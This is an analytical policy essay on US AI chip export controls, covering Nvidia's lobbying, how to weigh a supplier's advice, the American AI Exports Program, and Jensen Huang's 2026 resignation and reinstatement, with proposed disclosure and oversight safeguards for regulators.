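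The usual correction for market movements also works badly here. American shares rallied on the day of Huang's return, as Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026) reports, but Nvidia is a large part of the market. If it makes up 8% of an index, a 33% rise in its shares lifts the index by 2.6% even if no other share moves. If Nvidia's sensitivity to the index is 1.5, the standard calculation would subtract 4 percentage points that Nvidia caused. The analyst should use an index that excludes Nvidia.

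Comparing Nvidia with other companies would help more. The rule also covers AMD's chips, but AMD did not lose its chief executive. If AMD had an abnormal return of −3% on November 17 and Nvidia had one of −8%, the rule could explain the drop of 3 percentage points they share, and Nvidia's own troubles would more likely explain the other 5. This is only a rough guide, since AMD might gain from a crisis at its main rival. Data-centre operators in Malaysia would make a cleaner test, because the rule directly threatens their business and who runs Nvidia matters much less to them.

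Rental prices offer another way around the problem, since an hour on a chip is worth about the same whoever controls Nvidia. If the rule had quickly released many chips from Chinese customers, rents should have dropped. In the week to November 28, an hour on a B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52 and the H100 and H200 also became more expensive, while the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). These changes don't fit a general release of chips. The fall in the B300 might reflect the loss of Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware, but a single week is too short to tell, and most of the customers have until February to leave.

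### A checklist for a company's figures

A rise in a company's sales, orders or share price can come from customers who want the product, from people preparing for a policy, or from a state that is paying or instructing the buyers. The table lists how each cause would normally show up in other figures.

| What to check | Customers' demand | Expected policy | State support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders after the deadline or budget date | Continue at about the same level | Drop sharply | Follow the next budget |
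| Chips already delivered | In use, with few idle hours | In warehouses or held as spares | Installed, but often underused |
| Rental prices | Rise in most countries | Rise where supply is about to stop | Stay low despite high chip sales |
| Who pays | Customers, from what their users pay them | Customers, earlier than usual | Public funds or state-owned companies |
| Similar companies that the policy doesn't cover | Also growing | Little change | Growing more slowly |
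| Buyers who are free to choose a rival | Still buy | Buy whichever product they may lose | Often buy the rival's |

Few cases will fit neatly in one column. State-owned buyers support Huawei's sales, but its private customers also wait more than a year for the latest chips, which suggests real demand in a market that Nvidia can hardly enter. The test in the last row would best show how much of that demand is for Huawei's chips in particular, but it requires a group of Chinese buyers whom neither government restricts.

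When the indicators conflict, physical figures deserve the most weight, because electricity use, chips installed and hours rented are hard to change just for appearances. Audited revenue comes next, provided the reader knows how the company assigns it to countries. A share price responds quickly but reflects everything investors have heard. An investment plan announced beside a president should count for very little until the company has started to pay for it.

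## How to weigh a supplier's advice on the policy that governs it

Officials who regulate AI chips learn much of what they know from the companies they regulate. Nvidia knows how hard it is for a Chinese developer to switch to Huawei's chips, how many chips TSMC can make for Nvidia, and what its customers plan to buy next. But it also earns more under some policies than others. The Next Web reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbies on exports while sitting on the president's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

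A recommendation means little if the company would have made it in any case. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that selling a certain chip to China would benefit the United States. The official also believes that Nvidia would recommend the sale 95% of the time if it were beneficial and 90% of the time if it were harmful. Once Nvidia has recommended it, the chance that the sale is beneficial is

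(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

The advice has raised the estimate by about one percentage point. If Nvidia had advised against the sale, the chance would have fallen to 33%, because companies rarely advise against sales that would earn them money. The facts and reasons that come with the advice can still be valuable, since the official can check them.

### Nvidia's argument, step by step

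Nvidia's case for exports has four steps:

1. Developers who build on Nvidia's chips come to depend on American technology.
2. If the United States refuses to sell to China, Chinese developers will buy from Huawei and its Chinese competitors, which will then improve faster.
3. Those companies will go on to sell to the rest of the world and push American technology out.
4. A larger market share for Nvidia therefore makes the United States stronger.

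Some officials have adopted the conclusion. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote "Winning the AI race = market share", according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). But the conclusion also requires that these benefits outweigh the harm the chips could do in a rival's hands, a premise its supporters often leave out.

Huang accepts part of this. In his Senate statement, he said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. When Senator Katie Britt asked why Nvidia should sell to China at all, he replied that older American products should be able to compete abroad if the government permits it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The dispute is therefore largely about how good the exported chips should be. An older chip wins customers only while it is better than Huawei's,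 so the chips Nvidia wants to export will have to improve whenever Huawei's do.

### Whether American chips bring customers to American AI

Developers who use Nvidia's chips do depend on them. They write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite much of that code to switch to Huawei's equivalent. According to AI Frontiers, 100 of 103 Chinese AI models from 2024 were trained on American hardware.

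But the developers used that hardware to build Chinese models, which compete with American ones. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Many Western companies now run Chinese models on American chips. Nvidia has kept these companies as customers, but American AI developers may have lost them.

Supporters of exports often compare AI with 5G phone networks, where Huawei won customers around the world. AI Frontiers answers that a country with Huawei's 5G equipment also has to use Huawei's software, whereas an AI chip can run anybody's model. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the executive order on AI exports, has acknowledged this problem, writing that the United States could end up subsidising data centres abroad that run Chinese models.

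Dependence on the hardware alone could still give Washington influence over Chinese companies. Saari (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Nvidia’s Geopolitical Strategy*, describes when they would stay with Nvidia:

performance gap + cost of switching > perceived risk of depending on Nvidia

Nvidia's strategy was to sell chips good enough that Chinese companies would keep buying them despite the risk of depending on an American supplier, leaving Chinese rivals short of customers and money. American politicians then made that risk look greater by talking about tracking exported chips and getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. On September 17, 2025, China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's H20 chip.

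That episode shows a weakness in the strategy. Chinese dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington might exploit it, and Chinese officials can see this too. A developer also does most of the work of switching only once, so if it rewrites its software for Huawei's chips during a ban, it has less reason to return to Nvidia when the ban ends. Repeatedly imposing and lifting controls may therefore reduce Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia more than either a steady ban or steady sales would.

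### Whether refusing to sell creates rivals

Huawei gained customers when the controls pushed Nvidia out, but a shortage of memory now limits its output more than a shortage of orders does. Nvidia's warning also has some support from people who do not sell chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail, because Chinese laboratories find more efficient methods and smuggling keeps growing. It recommends adding limits on who can train powerful models, what users can run on them and who can reach them through the cloud, rather than selling more chips. An official can therefore agree with Nvidia that the controls are being circumvented and still reject its advice.

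There is less evidence that Chinese suppliers are about to take over other markets. David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. AI Frontiers replied in December 2025 that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips and was unlikely to do so before meeting demand at home. Nearly a year later, Huawei's Chinese customers were still waiting more than a year for its latest chips. Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027.

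Beijing might still send a few thousand chips to a friendly government for political reasons, and Huawei's output could grow if China solves its memory problem. Nvidia is well placed to notice either development early. Officials could ask it to list the contracts outside China that it has lost to Huawei, with the prices and the customers' reasons. A long list would be much better evidence of Huawei's competition abroad than speeches about global leadership.

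Another argument for exports is that foreign revenue pays for research on the next generation of chips. Nvidia has put its opportunity in China at $50 billion, according to Saari. Even if all of that came in a single year, it would be about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at the pace of its latest quarter. That is enough to give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby, but its research does not currently depend on it. The argument would be stronger if other customers were buying less.

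### Selling chips or renting them out

AI Frontiers recommends that American companies rent out more computing power and sell fewer chips. A cloud provider can watch its customers and cut them off if necessary. It can also let them use an American model without giving them the model's parameters, so they cannot retrain it to remove the safeguards.

Renting out a chip can bring in about as much as selling one. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 that customers rent 80% of the time brings in about $19,200 a year. An H200, which is somewhat better, sells once, for about $25,000. The rent has to cover the chip, the building and the electricity, but the payments continue for years.

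Most of that rent would go to Microsoft or Amazon. Nvidia sells the same number of chips either way, but it has a commercial reason to prefer foreign buyers. Customers with American headquarters provide more than two-thirds of its revenue, and several of the largest, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. Nvidia is safer with many buyers around the world than with a few that may switch to their own chips. Broadening its customer base is a sensible aim for the company, but it has little to do with national security.

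Renting reduces the risk only if the provider monitors its customers, and the major American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much they rent to Chinese customers. Some governments will also refuse to run their hospitals or ministries on machines that a foreign company can switch off.

Recent agreements combine the two approaches. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (November 23, 2026) set out plans to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 would go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centres in Qatar that American companies run. The U.S. government can give orders to those companies much more easily than to QAI.

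### The American AI Exports Program

The Trump administration built a programme on the idea that American market share serves the nation. Under the American AI Exports Program, which follows from Executive Order 14320 of July 2025, groups of companies assemble packages of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American diplomats offer a menu of these packages to foreign governments and other customers. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the companies in a chosen package get help from officials, faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI, which it has also put into the programme's title.

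The Commerce Department had received 78 applications to its AI export program by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On November 16 it named the first 33 packages, the same day it published the rule restricting remote access. One comes from the software company Salesforce, which runs its services on its own cloud in the United States, so its foreign customers would be renting computing power.

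These numbers count sellers and do not show whether any foreign customer has chosen an American system because of the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Suppose companies sell $2 billion in Indonesia through a package, but had already agreed on $1.8 billion of that before they applied. The programme has added $200 million, and its cost should be compared with that figure. The department could measure this by asking every applicant to list the customers it was already negotiating with.

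The requirement to offer a full package was a reasonable answer to Ball's worry about American chips running Chinese models, but an incomplete one, since a customer may be able to install a different model later. On November 30 the department was due to open a second phase, in which companies can apply for help with a single deal without offering the full package. If a company uses it to export chips alone, the government will be promoting the kind of sale the original design was meant to avoid.

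The promise of faster reviews also creates a conflict inside the Commerce Department, which both promotes these exports and judges whether they are safe. Officials said in July that Commerce and the State Department lacked the staff for the growing work of promoting American business abroad. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, which supports the programme, calls for rigorous and consistent security rules to go with it, and applying those rules will also take staff time.

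### What other suppliers want

Nvidia is one of several AI suppliers with advice to give, and their interests conflict in useful ways. In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that a decision-maker can learn a great deal from biased advisers if the advisers' interests conflict and the decision-maker can verify what they report. Each adviser then has a reason to reveal the facts that another has left out.

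| Supplier | Main source of revenue | Policy that would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers, such as Nvidia | Selling chips | Permission to export to as many buyers as possible |
| Cloud providers, such as Microsoft | Renting out chips | First claim on scarce chips, and freedom to rent them abroad |
| AI developers, such as Anthropic | Selling the use of models | Plenty of chips for themselves and few for competitors |
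| Equipment makers, such as ASML | Selling machines to chip factories | Permission to sell to factories everywhere, including China |

Suppliers' public positions mostly follow their revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given them priority over Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia opposed it. Anthropic has argued for strict controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese developers that compete with it. ASML made more than a third of its sales in China in 2024, and its executives have warned that controls will push China to develop its own machines, much as Nvidia warns about chips. American equipment makers' main complaint is that they face controls their Japanese and Dutch competitors don't.

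Commercial interest explains some positions less well. Microsoft asked the government to relax the Diffusion Rule's limits on middle-tier countries, although SemiAnalysis expected the rule to favour the large American cloud companies. Microsoft was planning data centres in some of those countries, so it may have cared more about growth there than about hurting smaller rivals. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, which one of its executives said would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Giving up its own revenue is better evidence of sincerity than asking Nvidia to give some up. But a sincere company can still be wrong, and the decision also made it harder for Chinese competitors to copy Anthropic's models.

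An official can also consult a company that the policy affects differently. Barring ASML from selling lithography machines to China costs ASML money but helps Nvidia by limiting what Huawei can produce. Nvidia therefore has a reason to point out weaknesses in the equipment controls that ASML might not mention. None of the suppliers in the table loses revenue directly if an exported chip improves a rival's weapons, so the Defense Department has to raise that risk.

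### How much lobbying the public can see

American law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spend on lobbying, which bills they lobby on, and which agencies they lobby. Companies do not have to disclose which side they took, list their meetings, or name executives who spend less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying. Spending totals are a poor measure of Nvidia's influence because Huang seems to do much of its most important lobbying in person.

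On December 3, 2025, Huang met President Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee behind closed doors, according to Fortune (2025). The following week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Huang had been asking for such sales for months, so the timing doesn't prove that the meetings caused the decision.

In June 2026 Huang declined to testify at a public hearing and then had a private dinner with Republican senators. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren contrasted his absence from the hearing with the time he had found for "a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago", Trump's club in Florida. She had earlier criticised him for lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. Warren is a political opponent of both Nvidia and the president, so her account of Huang's motives should be treated as cautiously as his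 own. More basically, the public can't check what he told officials in private.

### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang's resignation on November 12, 2026 showed how much Nvidia and the government had come to depend on each other. He left after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board appointed a committee of independent directors to investigate whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The chair said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*), but it reinstated him a few days later.

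The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* reports that shareholders and thousands of employees called for Huang's return, but that Trump created the conditions for it. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times, says that Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation. At the end of the following week, Trump asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang. Vance then worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not regard Huang as a security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges.

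Huang confirmed part of this in his Senate testimony, saying that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vance had offered to have administration officials give the board assurances about his return. In its vaguer announcement, Nvidia said the board had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and was therefore confident that his return posed no security risk.

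The board needed this help because only the government knew what its intelligence agencies had found. But the government also licenses Nvidia's exports, and the president had publicly asked for Huang's return, so the directors could hardly treat its assurance as neutral. They also voted before completing their own investigation, which Nvidia says will continue.

The assurance about criminal charges may also mean less than it seems. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief, and a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But when Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about smuggling, he answered "Not that I recall", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. The lack of evidence is reassuring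 only if somebody has looked for it, though investigators can do that without interviewing the chief executive.

The government depended on Nvidia too. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 25% since Huang left, enough to hurt millions of investors. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) links the president's push to economic concerns, and Trump said the fall had made it "a lot easier to convince them". The administration also relies on Nvidia for its plans to sell American AI abroad, and is reportedly about to name it a national champion alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

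### Telling capture from direction

An industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the industry's interests at the public's expense. A state directs a company, by contrast, when it makes the company do things it would not choose to do. Capture and direction are easy to confuse when the company and the state want the same outcome, so the most useful evidence comes from occasions when they disagree.

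The rule on remote access is evidence against simple regulatory capture, because it cost Nvidia business. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the Huang affair. But the rule came out four days after Huang resigned, when he had less influence than at any time in years. A better test will come after the public comment period closes in January 2027. If the Commerce Department then loosens the parts Nvidia dislikes without new evidence to support the change, that would suggest capture.

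Another comparison is between licence approvals for Nvidia and for AMD, which sells similar chips but has had no comparable rescue from the White House. If approvals rise for both companies after November 2026, the policy has probably changed, but if they rise only for Nvidia, on similar applications, the company may be getting special treatment. Records showing that political appointees overruled technical staff after calls from Nvidia would be stronger evidence of special treatment.

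To show that the state directed Nvidia's board, an investigator would need to know what the directors would have done if left alone. They had publicly ruled out Huang's return, so their minutes for November 18 to 23 are important evidence. If the minutes show that intelligence officials answered a specific security concern, the board may have made a normal decision with better information. If the directors mostly discussed export licences or the president's anger, the state was choosing the company's chief executive. Senator Pete Ricketts has called for subpoenas of the directors, who could explain their reasons under oath.

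The phone records also matter because Huang's allies seem to have acted before Trump did, which could mean that they persuaded the government to put pressure on the board for Huang's benefit. Trump may equally have had his own reasons. Capture and direction can also occur together, if a company gets favourable rules and the government gets investments, political support or a say in appointments. Investigators would have to look at the favours on both sides over several months to detect such an exchange, since each favour may look reasonable alone.

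### Safeguards for taking a supplier's advice

Disclosure should cover suppliers' advice as well as the money they spend on lobbying. Officials could publish a record of each meeting with a supplier within a month, including the subject and any documents they received, but leaving out real trade secrets. Advisers such as Huang should not take part in the science council's discussions of rules that affect their companies' sales.

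Companies should also sign their factual claims, so that somebody is responsible if they are false. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, after inspections gave it the impression that Megaspeed did not want it to look at some of the boxes. Huang says he still did not believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips. A duty to correct earlier statements would have given officials the inspection result and let them judge for themselves. Nvidia's new chief compliance officer, who will report to a committee of directors, would be a suitable signatory.

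The government needs independent technical staff because some claims sound reassuring until an expert reads them closely. Nvidia told the government in licence applications that China's army was unlikely to depend on American technology, Mollman reports. Even if that is true, the army could use 2,000 American chips without depending on them. Engineers at BIS could also test how long it takes to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, instead of relying on Nvidia's estimate.

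People on both sides of the debate over export controls agree that BIS needs more resources. CNAS (2025), which wants stricter enforcement, calls the bureau chronically understaffed and underfunded. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, opposes new mandates but wants Congress to give BIS more money to enforce the existing ones. Companies may prefer a better-funded regulator to a stricter law, so her request isn't entirely against their interests. Still, Congress rarely hears the same request from both sides. Congress should pay for the staff from general taxes rather than a share of chip sales, so that their salaries don't depend on approving exports.

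**Published reasons for licences** would let outsiders check whether officials apply the same standard to each company. American law keeps most details of licence applications confidential, so BIS could publish a short summary after six months. For example, it might record that officials approved the sale of 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company for training language models because they found no military links and no American customers were waiting for the same chips. The summary should also record whether the Defense, State or Energy Department objected, since all three can review applications. If BIS later refused a similar request from AMD, it would have to explain the difference.
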